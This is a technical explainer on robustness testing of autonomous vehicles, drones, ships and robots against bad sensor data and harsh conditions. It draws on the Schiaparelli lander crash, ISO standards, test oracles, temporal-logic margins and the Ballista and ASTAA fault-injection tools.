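# Robustness testing of autonomous systems against invalid sensor inputs and environmental disturbances

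## What robustness testing is and why autonomous systems need their own version

Robustness testing means deliberately giving a system bad data or putting it in harsh surroundings to see whether it still behaves acceptably. For an autonomous system (a car, drone, ship or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements), the bad data might be a camera image with a block of dead pixels, or a position fix that arrives two seconds late. The harsh surroundings might be fog, low sun, a crosswind or a heavy swell. Computer scientists first used robustness testing on operating systems and software libraries, and engineers had to change much of it to test machines that move.

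The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component "can function correctly in the ...". In *Robustness of software*, Ladkin (2020) traces this wording back to at least 1990. He wrote after a barrister had told an English court that the Post Office's Horizon transaction system was "robust". Among other things, he objects that, because robustness is defined as a degree, it makes little sense to ask whether a system is robust, only how robust it is, with an answer such as "98%" or "seldom".

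Invalid inputs and stressful conditions need separate treatment. For ordinary software, an input is invalid when it falls outside what the program accepts, such as text where a number belongs. Ladkin gives the example of a hospital database of body temperatures. An entry of 34 °C is invalid if the programmer has set the range at 35 to 38 °C, but valid if the range is 33 to 40 °C. If a nurse measures 38 °C but types 36, Ladkin calls the entry mistaken rather than invalid, because 36 °C is a possible temperature.

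That sense of "invalid input" is too narrow for a vehicle. If a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) reports open road where a truck is standing, every number may be within the allowed range, and the vehicle may still hit the truck. For autonomous systems, the term has to cover data that is malformed, out of range, inconsistent, missing, late or wrong about the world.

Ladkin also argues that stressful environmental conditions hardly apply to software. Heat or damp can stop a computer, but they don't change the result of adding 2 and 3. This is fair for software on its own, but in a vehicle the weather affects the computation through the sensors. Fog, for example, scatters the laser pulses the program uses to calculate distances. Wind and waves also push the vehicle directly, so a correct steering command can produce the wrong path. Both kinds of outside conditions, those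 that degrade sensing and those that push the vehicle, are called environmental disturbances.

How much disturbance a vehicle should withstand depends on its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it to operate in. A delivery robot's domain might be dry pavements, daylight and walking speed. A tester expects the robot to do its job within those conditions. Outside them, such as on an icy road at night, it should stop safely rather than carry on, and a tester can check for that too.

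### From sensor to movement

Most autonomous systems work as a chain. Sensors take measurements, and perception software turns them into an estimate of where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Planning software then picks a path or manoeuvre, and control software commands the motors, rudders or brakes so that the vehicle follows it.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as its example. A localisation program combines readings from a laser scanner with measurements of the robot's own motion to continually estimate its position. A navigation program uses that estimate to steer around tables. As the robot moves, the scanner's readings change and the process repeats. A bad value from the scanner can therefore cause errors at any later step, and if it changes how the robot moves, it can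 also affect the scanner's next readings.

### The loss of Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reconstructs its descent on behalf of the inquiry board he chaired.

The parachute opened at 14:45:23 on 19 October and set the lander swinging. The rotation rate about one axis exceeded the range of the inertial measurement unit, which measures how fast the craft rotates, so the unit raised a saturation flag. The guidance software estimated the craft's attitude (which way it points) by adding up rotation rates over time. While the flag was set, the software used the top-of-range rate throughout, as if the lander were turning steadily in one direction. If that rate is ω and the flag stays set for a time T, the error in the attitude estimate is ωT minus the actual rotation. When a craft swings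 to and fro, its actual rotation largely cancels out, so the error depends mostly on T.

The engineers believed T was 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate pre-flight simulations had shown to be possible, 15 milliseconds adds about two degrees of error. The flag actually lasted much longer, and the estimate was off by about 165 degrees, which would have meant the lander was hanging almost upside down.

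This did no harm at first. The swinging died away, the front shield dropped off on schedule, and the radar altimeter came on and worked properly. But the radar measures distance along its own line of sight, so the software calculated altitude by multiplying that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a range of 4 km would give an altitude of roughly −3.9 km.

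A consistency check between the radar and the inertial estimates failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned only for radar faults, and because the craft could not land without the radar, the programmed response was to use the radar data anyway. The software had no check for an impossible altitude. It released the parachute and ran the thrusters for 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) gives the planned duration as 30 seconds. The thrusters shut off at an altitude of about 3.7 km, and the lander hit the ground about 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

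Engineers have standard terms for a sequence like this. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

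On the lander, the fault was the overlong flag and the way the guidance software handled it. The error was the wrong attitude in the computer's memory, and later the negative altitude. The failure began when the lander released its parachute. Avižienis and colleagues add that an outside cause can do harm only if the system already has a weakness that allows it, which they call a vulnerability. A robustness test supplies the outside cause to find the vulnerability.

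The board's tests found that the measuring unit worked normally under high angular acceleration, and the board concluded that engineers should have expected rotation fast enough to saturate it. This stressful physical condition led to invalid data inside the craft. The software did not crash, and according to specialists who advised the board, it did what its specification required. Ladkin calls software "perfectly robust" in the standard sense if its developers have guaranteed the absence of run-time errors, which halt a program with an error message. Schiaparelli's software might well have met that standard, which suggests that the standard covers little of what can go wrong when software steers a vehicle.

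### Why methods for ordinary software fall short

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, also opens with Schiaparelli. Relying on an early account, it attributes the loss to timing inconsistencies between sensors. The inquiry found a different cause, but the paper's argument about testing does not depend on it. Members of the team had earlier built Ballista, a tool that called operating-system functions with awkward values. By 2018 they had spent five years testing 17 robots, vehicles and robotics libraries and had concluded that testing one bad function call at a time was of limited use for such systems.

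One reason is that an autonomous system keeps a lot of internal state, such as a map, a position estimate and a partly completed mission. Sending a bad value to a component that has not finished starting up, or has not yet exchanged opening messages with its neighbours, tests almost nothing. The tester has to get the whole system working first and keep watching after the bad value has gone. On Schiaparelli, the attitude estimate went wrong when the parachute opened, nearly a minute and a half before the first wrong action.

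Timing matters as well. The output of much ordinary software is just as correct a moment later. But when a car approaches a parked van at 20 metres per second, a distance measurement that arrives half a second late is off by 10 metres, even if the sensor measured it perfectly.

Autonomous systems also divide their work among many components, which run at the same time and exchange messages over a network. No single function receives all the relevant inputs, so the tester has to decide which message to corrupt and when. Chur and colleagues point out that the components update at different rates and that sensors and motors vary from run to run, so the same test may not give the same result twice.

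Feedback causes testers the most trouble, because each sensor reading shapes the next action and each action changes the next reading. Suppose a tester replaces a drone's sensor data with an invented stream. If the drone banks left while the invented data show it flying straight, the rest of the test represents a situation that could not occur. Hutchison and colleagues avoid this by altering chosen values in live messages and leaving the rest alone, which keeps the feedback loop running. They can then also test whether a controller stays stable when an occasional reading is nonsense.

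These systems can also cause harm without a software crash. Hutchison and colleagues observe that a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit near people is more dangerous than one left stationary when its software aborts, so the test oracle (the rule for deciding whether a run passed) has to cover more than crashes.

### Malfunctions, and the limits of a design that works

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of hazards in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because of a random hardware failure or a programming fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that are dangerous without any such fault, because their specification is incomplete or their performance is inadequate. Its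 examples of causes include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input and to diverse environmental conditions, which ISO considers particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. Engineers who work under ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe, and they check that assumption under ISO 21448.

ISO 26262 covers the case where a car fails to brake in an emergency because its camera's image sensor has lost pixels, while ISO 21448 covers the case where the camera works but the software misses a pedestrian against low sun. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) divides the defects of cameras, lidars and radars the same way, placing hardware, calibration and software defects under ISO 26262 and interference from the environment under ISO 21448. In practice the two standards overlap, since ISO lists the effects of weather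 and electromagnetic interference under both. ISO has marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision.

It makes sense to cover both standards in one test campaign. Perception software receives only data, and a blurred patch in an image may look much the same whether a scratched lens or a raindrop caused it. Causes also combine often enough that Possenti and colleagues give combinations their own category.

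Road standards did not apply to the Schiaparelli lander, but its crash is a good example of a combination, because it took both the parachute's violent swinging and a flag that lasted longer than the expected 15 milliseconds. A test with a broken measuring unit would have missed the problem, because the unit worked. A simulation of the violent swinging could also have missed the problem if it had used the expected flag duration, because the board thought the landing would probably have succeeded with a flag that short.

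### Functional tests and tests against an attacker

The restaurant robot that Chur and colleagues describe must reach the tables, avoid running into people and not exceed 0.8 metres per second. A functional test checks whether it meets those requirements with working sensors on an ordinary floor. A robustness test checks the same requirements under degraded conditions, for example with every third laser scan dropped. The pass criteria may also change. If a robot with a failing scanner stops and calls for help, it has not delivered the food, but many testers would still pass it.

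Security testers may feed a system the same bad values as robustness testers, but they are concerned with values an attacker chooses rather than those caused by wear, weather or programming errors. A robustness tester can ask how often a condition occurs and weight the result accordingly, whereas an attacker picks whichever input does the most damage, however rarely it would occur by chance. The standards treat the two subjects separately, and ISO covers attacks on vehicles in its own document, ISO/SAE 21434. The techniques overlap more. Hutchison and colleagues based their method of altering live messages partly on the man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder intercepts and rewrites messages between two parties. A robustness test may therefore happen to reveal a security hole, but a clean set of results is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

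### Where the tests run

Testers work in four main settings, which differ in how much of the vehicle and its surroundings is real.

To test with **recorded data**, the tester alters logs from real drives and plays them to the software. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit for this fault injection (the deliberate introduction of defects), with 94 routines that imitate defects in camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. The method is inexpensive, and the background noise in the data is real. But the recorded car brakes when its driver braked, whatever the software under test would have done, so the tester can find out that the software missed a pedestrian but not whether the car would have hit her.

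In **simulation**, the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings are all computer models. This allows closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. Simulation dominates research. Of the 59 papers that Chur and colleagues classed under test environments, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern real-world tests. The accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the models. ESA simulated many randomly varied landings, but its parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy, which, according to the board's analysis, could by itself explain the high rotation rates.

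**Hardware-in-the-loop** testing connects real electronics, usually the vehicle's computer and sometimes its sensors, to a simulator that reproduces everything else in real time. Schiaparelli's test bench of this type included a version of the measuring unit. The engineers could not make that unit register simulated motion, so they used it only to check wiring and polarity and left it out of the closed-loop tests. After the unit was delivered, no one tested how it behaved in saturation.

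In **vehicle-in-the-loop** testing, the whole vehicle runs on a track or rollers while a simulator supplies part of its surroundings, such as a pedestrian who exists only in the camera feed. The tyres, brakes and delays are real, but nobody is hit if the car fails to stop. Each run takes about as long as a real drive, so testers can try far fewer conditions than in simulation.

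## Deciding whether a test has failed

Before any test starts, the tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the system has failed. The simplest oracles detect only when a program stops working, but they take almost no effort to set up and work on any system. To detect subtler failures, the tester has to know more about what the vehicle should be doing.

### Crashes and hangs

In *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* (1997), Koopman, Sung and colleagues sorted operating system failures into five classes whose initials spell CRASH. They tested five operating systems by calling functions with up to 2,059 combinations of valid and invalid values per system, and watched the results from a second computer.

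| Class | What happens | How the testers recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The failure spreads beyond the program that made the call and may bring down the whole computer | The test program and the program that restarts it both stop answering |
| Restart | The program hangs until someone kills and restarts it | The program stops answering, but the operating system still lists it as active |
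| Abort | The program ends abnormally | The program has disappeared |
| Silent | The system accepts an invalid value and reports no error | The log shows success where an error code belongs |
| Hindering | The system reports the wrong error | The log shows an error code that does not fit the mistake |

The classes are ordered from most to least severe for an office workstation, but Koopman and colleagues point out that other users may want a different order. Designers of fault-tolerant systems usually assume that a broken part will stop quickly and visibly, so they may worry more about a program that hangs or continues with bad data than about one that aborts. Vehicles are similar. If a steering program aborts, a supervising program can detect this and apply the brakes, but if the steering program hangs, the motors may keep following its last command.

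The operating system that looked best also depended on the failure class. FTX, which ran on high-availability computers, was the only one of the five with no Restart failures, but QNX did better on Silent failures. The team reported each class separately rather than combining them into one score.

Ballista, the later tool from the same university, used an even simpler oracle. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) treats "doesn't crash, doesn't hang" as a sufficient specification. The operating system can report an abnormal ending, and a timer can catch a hang. Ballista could therefore test 233 functions on ten operating systems without a description of what each function was supposed to do, and it found robustness problems in between 42% and 63% of them.

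Ballista could not find Silent or Hindering failures, because a tester can recognise them only by knowing the right response to each call. Kropp and colleagues accept that a function can be robust by their measure and still give wrong answers. Schiaparelli's guidance software came close to a Silent failure when it kept running on a wrong attitude estimate.

### Bounds and safety invariants

A tester who knows a little about the vehicle can add simple bounds. Hutchison and colleagues include checks that a value stays within a limit, that a message meets its deadline and that an output has the right size. A check for negative altitude, which Schiaparelli lacked, is another simple bound.

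Even a simple bound can be wrong. The software on one robotic vehicle that the team tested compared the vehicle's speed with a limit without taking the absolute value. In reverse, the speed was negative, so it always passed the check. A tester who wrote "speed must not exceed 5 metres per second" and applied it to the same signed value would have missed the fault too.

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a run, whatever the input. For example, Hutchison and colleagues require that a robot not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Other invariants involve time, such as a rule that the cooling fans must never be off for more than 10 seconds while the motors are on. A monitoring program starts a timer when the motors are on and the fans are off, resets it when either changes, and reports a violation if the timer passes 10 seconds. In one system with a written safety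 specification, 64% of the bugs the team found violated the specification without causing a crash or hang, so checking only for crashes and hangs would have missed them.

The monitor also needs trustworthy data. In simulation it can read the vehicle's true speed and position, but on a real vehicle it often has only the messages between components. If the tester makes the speed sensor read low, a monitor that relies on the same sensor will judge a speeding vehicle to be within the limit. An independent measurement, for example from a roadside radar, avoids this.

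Afzal (2021), in *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems*, notes that correctness for robots is often inexact and difficult to specify. She developed a program that groups recordings of a system's behaviour into common patterns and uses the patterns to recognise erroneous runs. This is appealing when nobody has written a specification, but in robustness testing it may flag an emergency landing as an error because it is unusual, even when landing is the right response to a failed sensor. It may also miss a mistake that the system makes every time.

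### Loss of performance

Testers measure how well a system does its job in addition to checking safety invariants, because a robot that never leaves its charging station can satisfy all of them. They compare the system's performance in disturbed and undisturbed runs.

*S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues, 2024) did this for three driving programs from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 rounds of a competition in the CARLA driving simulator. Each run earned a driving score D = R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the factor for a collision is 0.5, one collision halves the score and two cut it to a quarter.

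The team repeated the drive under up to nine conditions, depending on which sensors the program used:

- a partly covered camera or lidar
- bad weather
- traffic unlike that in the training data
- black and white specks in the camera image
- lidar beams that had stopped working
- random errors in the satellite positioning, inertial unit or speedometer

For each condition, the team divided the worst run's score by the undisturbed score and called the result the robustness ratio. They ranked the programs by the average of their worst scores across all conditions.

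| Program | Undisturbed score | Average disturbed score | Share of score kept | Average route completed under disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC (2020) | 12.5 | 8.3 | 0.66 | 28% |
| NEAT (2021) | 19.5 | 12.3 | 0.63 | 33% |
| InterFuser (2022) | 54.4 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 52% |

The share kept (the third column divided by the second) is almost the same for all three. LBC comes out slightly ahead, although it was by far the worst driver. A program that starts with a low score can lose only a few points. Omeiza and colleagues warn that LBC is not a safe or capable driver despite its high ratios, so a robustness ratio should be read alongside the raw score.

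The ratios for single conditions are more useful because they show which sensors a program depends on. InterFuser kept 93% of its score with a partly covered camera but only 29% with a partly covered lidar. NEAT kept almost none of its score when the camera image was noisy. But because the team used the worst run for each condition, the ratio also depends on how many runs they made. A program has more chances to do badly in ten kinds of weather than in two, even if none of the ten is especially harsh.

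Consumer car testing has started to account for this kind of loss. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, made robustness a core element of its crash-avoidance assessment for 2026. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, the aim is to reward systems that work consistently under realistic variation as well as in ideal test conditions.

### Metamorphic relations

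Sometimes the tester has no correct answer to compare with the system's output. For example, several steering angles might be acceptable for a camera image of a bend, and nobody has written them down. The tester can still specify how the system's outputs for two related images should compare. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

Suppose a driving program steers 1 degree to the right on a clear image of a road. The tester adds light fog to the image and runs the program again. The road has not moved, so the two steering angles should be close:

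|angle in fog − angle in clear air| ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. If ε is 2 degrees, an answer of 1.5 degrees to the right passes, and an answer of 6 degrees to the left fails. The tester can decide this without knowing the ideal angle.

The expected relation between two test runs can be an inequality or a transformation as well as equality. For example, a car should usually drive no faster in fog than in clear air. If a tester rotates an entire simulated course by 90 degrees in still air, a drone's path should rotate with it.

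Early tools for self-driving cars, such as DeepTest and DeepRoad, changed the lighting or weather in road images and looked for inconsistent driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) also describes Decictor, which makes small changes to the surroundings that should not affect the best route, then looks for cases where the car departs from that route. People wrote most of the relations in this early work by hand. In *AutoMT* (2025), a language model extracts them from traffic rules, and another program checks whether each relation applies to a given test.

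That check is needed because a metamorphic relation can stop being true when conditions change. A car perhaps ought to stop in thick fog, so a tester who still demands the same behaviour as in clear air will report a false failure. A tester can also miss a real failure, because a program that steers into a barrier in both clear air and fog satisfies the relation. Metamorphic relations therefore work best alongside safety invariants, which would detect the collision.

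### Signal temporal logic and the requirement margin

Most of these oracles give only a yes or no, but it is often more useful to know how close a run came to failing. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), it dates from 2004 work by Maler and Nickovic, and a 2010 paper by Donzé and Maler covers measuring how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula.

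That measurement, the requirement margin, is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. Papers on temporal logic call the margin the robustness score, which is confusing because a ship can score high on a calm day without facing any disturbance. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules for calculating it for simple and combined requirements, and similar rules cover "always" and "eventually".

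| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| v is at least e | v − e |
| v is at most e | e − v |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A over the period |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A over the period |

Take the requirement "always stay more than 50 m from other vessels". If d(t) is the distance to the nearest vessel at time t, the margin is

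ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 50).

A ship whose closest approach is 62 m has a margin of +12, and one whose closest approach is 47 m has a margin of −3. At exactly 50 m the margin is zero, and the test fails because the requirement is "more than" 50 m.

Suppose the ship must also come within 20 m of its destination at some point. The margin for this requirement is the largest value of 20 minus the distance to the destination, in metres, during the run. If the ship's closest approach is 35 m, the margin is −15. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of +12 and −15, so the run fails even though the ship kept a safe distance throughout.

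Both numbers here are in metres. If one requirement concerns distance and another speed, the rule for "and" compares metres with metres per second, and one number may be smaller only because of its units. A tester can avoid this by dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity.

The margin also indicates how much noise one could add to the recorded signal before the verdict changed (*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, 2021). With a margin of +12, errors of less than 12 m in the recorded distances could not turn the pass into a failure. This applies only to errors in the recording, because if the ship's own radar had been wrong by 11 m during the voyage, the ship might have steered differently and come much closer.

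When the distance is uncertain, the tester can calculate a range of margins. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses such a range on board a ship to judge an encounter before it is over. In one example, the range runs from −1.0 to 2.4. The formula describes a dangerous encounter, so positive values are bad, and the ship takes evasive action as soon as the upper end rises above zero. For a requirement to keep a safe distance, negative values are bad, so an equally cautious tester would look at the lower end.

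### What the margin leaves out

The margin for an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment. If the minimum is 50 m, a ship that dips to 47 m for two seconds and one that stays there for four minutes both score −3. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) gives an example in which five margins of 1 get a combined score of 1, and so does one margin of 1 among five margins of 10.

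Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe the same problem on a road. A car has to cross its lane boundary to get round a broken-down vehicle. It crosses by the same distance in two of their example paths, but returns to its lane in only one. The standard margin for staying in lane is the same for both paths. The team's measure combines the size and duration of the breach, with a weight that sets how much duration counts.

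Another way to include duration is to require a total amount of time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) does this by sorting the margins. Suppose a tester samples a ship's distance once a minute for ten minutes and wants it to be outside the 50 m limit in at least eight samples. The margins, sorted from largest to smallest, are 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, −1, −2 and −3. The score is the eighth largest value, −1. It is negative because only seven samples were outside the limit, so the ship fails.

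Averaging the margins by which a system meets or breaks its requirements can hide serious failures. Halder and colleagues give the example of one requirement broken by 100 and another met by only 0.1. The average is about −50, which makes the breach look half as bad as it was.

Sampling can also hide a breach. If two vessels approach each other at 10 m/s and the tester records their distance every five seconds, their actual minimum distance may be up to 25 m less than the smallest recorded distance.

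### Disputed cases

When a ferry loses its radar and stops safely short of its destination, a tester may want to pass it on safety but fail it on the mission. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) allows this by scoring a ship separately on safety distance, mission and compliance with COLREG, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

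A single score can rank a car that collides with something above one that stops safely. Under the S-RAF formula, a car that stops safely after 30% of the route scores 30. If a collision halves the score, a car that hits something and then finishes the route scores 50. Halder and colleagues avoid this by ranking the requirements, with avoiding collisions first, progress second and lane-keeping third. They compare two paths on a lower requirement only if the paths tie on every higher one. Among their example paths, one that makes little progress but hits nothing ranks below a successful overtaking manoeuvre and above a path with a collision.

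Testers also disagree about near misses. A ferry that passes another vessel at 51 m has met a 50 m requirement, and a tester who calls the run a failure is in effect changing the requirement after the test. But a slightly stronger gust could have pushed the ferry inside the limit, so the small margin is worth reporting. Testers also use such margins to choose the next test. If the other captain turned away in time, the 51 m distance is weak evidence of the ferry's own ability to keep clear. In simulation, the tester can repeat the run with the other vessel holding its course.

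A system can also pass by luck. A car whose lidar has failed may drive straight ahead on an empty road and hit nothing. A test of Schiaparelli's descent that ended before the radar came on would also have recorded a pass, even though the attitude estimate was already wrong. In simulation, testers can expose these lucky passes by comparing the system's internal estimates with the true state.

Repeating a test shows whether its result was due to random variation. Afzal ran 16 simulated scenarios 20 times each and found that results often differed between runs of the same scenario. If a robot fails one run in five on average, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while 20 independent runs have about a 1% chance of missing it.

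### Outside the operational design domain

A delivery robot built for dry pavements still needs a safe response to ice, because a pavement can freeze during a trip while people are walking on it. When testing the robot on ice, the tester can drop the requirement to deliver but keep the requirements that protect people.

What counts as safe depends on the vehicle. A pavement robot can usually stop safely, but a drone has to land somewhere, and a ship that shuts down its engine near rocks may drift onto them. Even a car can increase the danger by stopping in a motorway lane.

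Some test conditions leave the system no safe response. If a simulated pedestrian appears 3 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car needs about 14 m to stop, even when braking hard at 8 m/s². Testers can learn almost nothing about the software from a failure in that run. Automatic test generators can produce many such cases. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* cites work by Han and Zhou that used metamorphic relations to separate genuine faults from false alarms.

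Engineers often ask for graceful degradation between normal operation and an emergency stop. The system should lose ability gradually as conditions get worse, giving up its less important functions first. A delivery robot in thickening fog might slow down, then avoid busy crossings, and only then stop.

Halder and colleagues describe a planner that fits this idea. The vehicle first looks for a path that meets every requirement. If none exists, it looks for one that breaks the less important requirements as little as possible. A human safety operator or an automated system should approve such a path. Without approval, the vehicle performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

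To test for graceful degradation, a tester can raise the severity level step by step and look at the result at each level. One robot might keep 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% of its performance at four levels of fog. Another might keep 100% at the first three levels and 35% at the fourth. Both average just under 84%, but operators of the second get no warning before it fails badly.

The vehicle also has to detect that something is wrong. The Software Engineering Institute (2021), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists fault detection, prevention and recovery among the tactics for making systems robust. A tester should therefore record when the vehicle detected the problem as well as what it did next. A vehicle that slows down in fog only because its computer is overloaded has not degraded gracefully, even if its speed looks sensible.

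### How the threshold changes the count

Many reports of robustness tests give the number of failures, which can depend heavily on the threshold for failure. Here are eight invented runs of a small ferry in waves.

| Run | Closest approach | Time within 50 m | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 m | none | reached its berth |
| B | 62 m | none | reached its berth |
| C | 56 m | none | stopped and called its operator |
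| D | 53 m | none | reached its berth |
| E | 51 m | none | reached its berth |
| F | 49 m | 2 seconds | reached its berth |
| G | 47 m | 4 minutes | reached its berth |
| H | 38 m | 15 seconds | reached its berth in waves higher than its design limit |

If the ferry must stay more than 45 m from other vessels, only run H fails. Three runs fail at a limit of 50 m, five at 55 m, and six at 60 m. Raising the limit from 45 m to 60 m increases the failure rate from one in eight to three in four, although the ferry's behavior is unchanged.

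Other choices can change the number of failures even if the limit stays at 50 m. If a tester also requires the ferry to reach its berth, run C fails too, for a total of four. If a tester instead ignores breaches shorter than five seconds and excludes waves beyond the design limit, runs F and H no longer count as failures, leaving only run G.

Whether a test has failed can depend on the limit chosen. In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), two simulated voyages had closest approaches of about 552 m and 597 m, so both would pass with a minimum distance of 550 m but fail with one of 600 m. The collision rules do not determine which limit to use. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical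 definition.

Testers can reduce the problem by choosing the threshold before they see the results and explaining its basis, such as the ship's stopping distance. They can also publish the margin for every run, so that a reader who thinks 50 m is too close can apply a different threshold and recount the failures.

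## Malformed and out-of-range data in a system's messages

The easiest bad inputs to produce are values that no working component should send, such as a speed that is not a number, an image whose stated size does not match its contents, or a timestamp earlier than the one before it. A tester can list these values once and reuse the list across systems. A plausible but wrong distance takes more work to produce because the tester has to know how the sensor fails.

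### Ballista's dictionary

Ballista drew its awkward values from a dictionary grouped by data type. Different functions take the same types of argument, so Kropp and colleagues needed only 190 values in 20 types to test 233 operating-system functions.

| Data type | Some of the values |
|---|---|
| Integer | 0, 1, −1, the largest integer the computer can store, powers of two and their neighbours |
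| Floating-point number | 0, 1, −1, π, very large and very small numbers of either sign |
| Pointer (a memory address) | null, −1, the address of memory that the program has already given back |
| Text | an empty string, a string of 64 kilobytes, a mixture of odd characters |
| File descriptor (a reference to an open file) | a file open only for reading, an empty file, a file deleted after opening |

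Ballista normally tried every combination of test values. The function that reads from a file takes a file descriptor (13 values), a memory buffer (15) and a length (16), which gives 3,120 tests. For the seven functions with more than 5,000 combinations, Ballista ran a random sample of 5,000. When the team compared sampling with the full set, the failure rates differed by less than one percentage point.

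The dictionary also contains ordinary values, because one bad argument can hide another. On several operating systems, a request to write zero bytes to a file succeeds whatever the other arguments are. A request with a normal length and a null buffer crashes the program, so a tester who used only extreme lengths could miss the fault.

Some test values need to be set up before the call. To test a function on a deleted file, Ballista created the file, opened it and deleted it, then called the function and cleaned up. A single call could therefore test a situation that a real program would reach only after several steps.

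In the 1998 study, failure rates on ten operating systems ranged from 9.99% for AIX to 22.69% for QNX. These are averages over functions, so each function counted equally, whether it had ten combinations or thousands. On HP-UX, Irix and LynxOS, one function could crash the whole computer. *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) extended the work to 15 systems and again found ways to crash a computer with one call. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and DeVale, 2000) reports more than two million tests on six versions of Windows, and similar tests on Linux.

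The project tested 30 systems in total. According to Hutchison and colleagues, most failed more than 10% of tests, and 57 functions could crash an entire operating system with one call. The team concluded that the same dictionary finds weaknesses in many different systems.

Bad values are far more common in the dictionary than in daily use, and one bug can cause hundreds of tests to fail, so a failure rate of 15% does not mean that 15% of calls fail in daily use. Kropp and colleagues say they wanted to find failures in exceptional situations, not to predict how often a system fails under normal conditions.

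Bad values can also come from sources other than a dictionary. In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy compared three methods at the interface between device drivers and the operating system: flipping single bits, which took the most time, substituting awkward values of the right data type, and substituting random values.

### Changing messages while the robot runs

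A robot's components communicate mostly by sending messages over a network. A message about the robot's motion might start with a timestamp and sequence number, followed by the robot's position, orientation and velocity. Hutchison and colleagues rebuilt Ballista around such messages at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) and named the result Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA). They used it on the 17 robots, vehicles and libraries mentioned earlier. According to NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, ASTAA works through external interfaces, so testers do not need a component's source code.

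The tester first writes a test specification by hand, mostly from the system's documentation. It lists the message types and their fields, explains how to start and shut down the system, and states the safety invariants. Templates help the tester turn requirements written in English into formulas that a program can check.

ASTAA then generates the test cases automatically. Each is a list of rules of this kind:

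> On channel X, from time t₁ to time t₂, put value v in field f of every message of type A.

Suppose the channel carries wheel measurements, the field is forward speed, the period runs from 12.0 to 12.5 seconds, and the value is NaN, the code that computers use for "not a number". If the robot sends 20 wheel messages a second, the rule changes about ten of them. ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the value from a dictionary for that type of field. (The nine floating-point values in the 1998 dictionary did not include NaN. The developers added to the dictionary over the years.)

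ASTAA applies the rule by intercepting the messages between components. It changes the forward speed when the rule requires it and passes on everything else, including the other fields of the same message. The robot therefore starts up normally, builds its map and sets off. It may be halfway through a turn when the bad value arrives, and the tester does not have to set up that situation. Correct speeds return half a second later, so the tester can also see whether the robot recovers.

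On a shared network, every component receives messages directly from every other. To intercept these messages, the tester has to replace the network with a star, in which each component connects only to the intercepting computer. This can require a lot of rewiring on a real vehicle, and it adds network traffic in simulation.

Where intercepting live messages was impractical, the team sometimes inserted false messages between the real ones. This is easier, but the real messages still arrive, and the tester cannot alter one field of a message that the control loop depends on. For a component without feedback, such as a library that converts coordinates, the tester can edit a recorded log and play it back. The team found more than half of the project's bugs by testing subsystems, so it probably found only a minority by intercepting live messages on whole robots.

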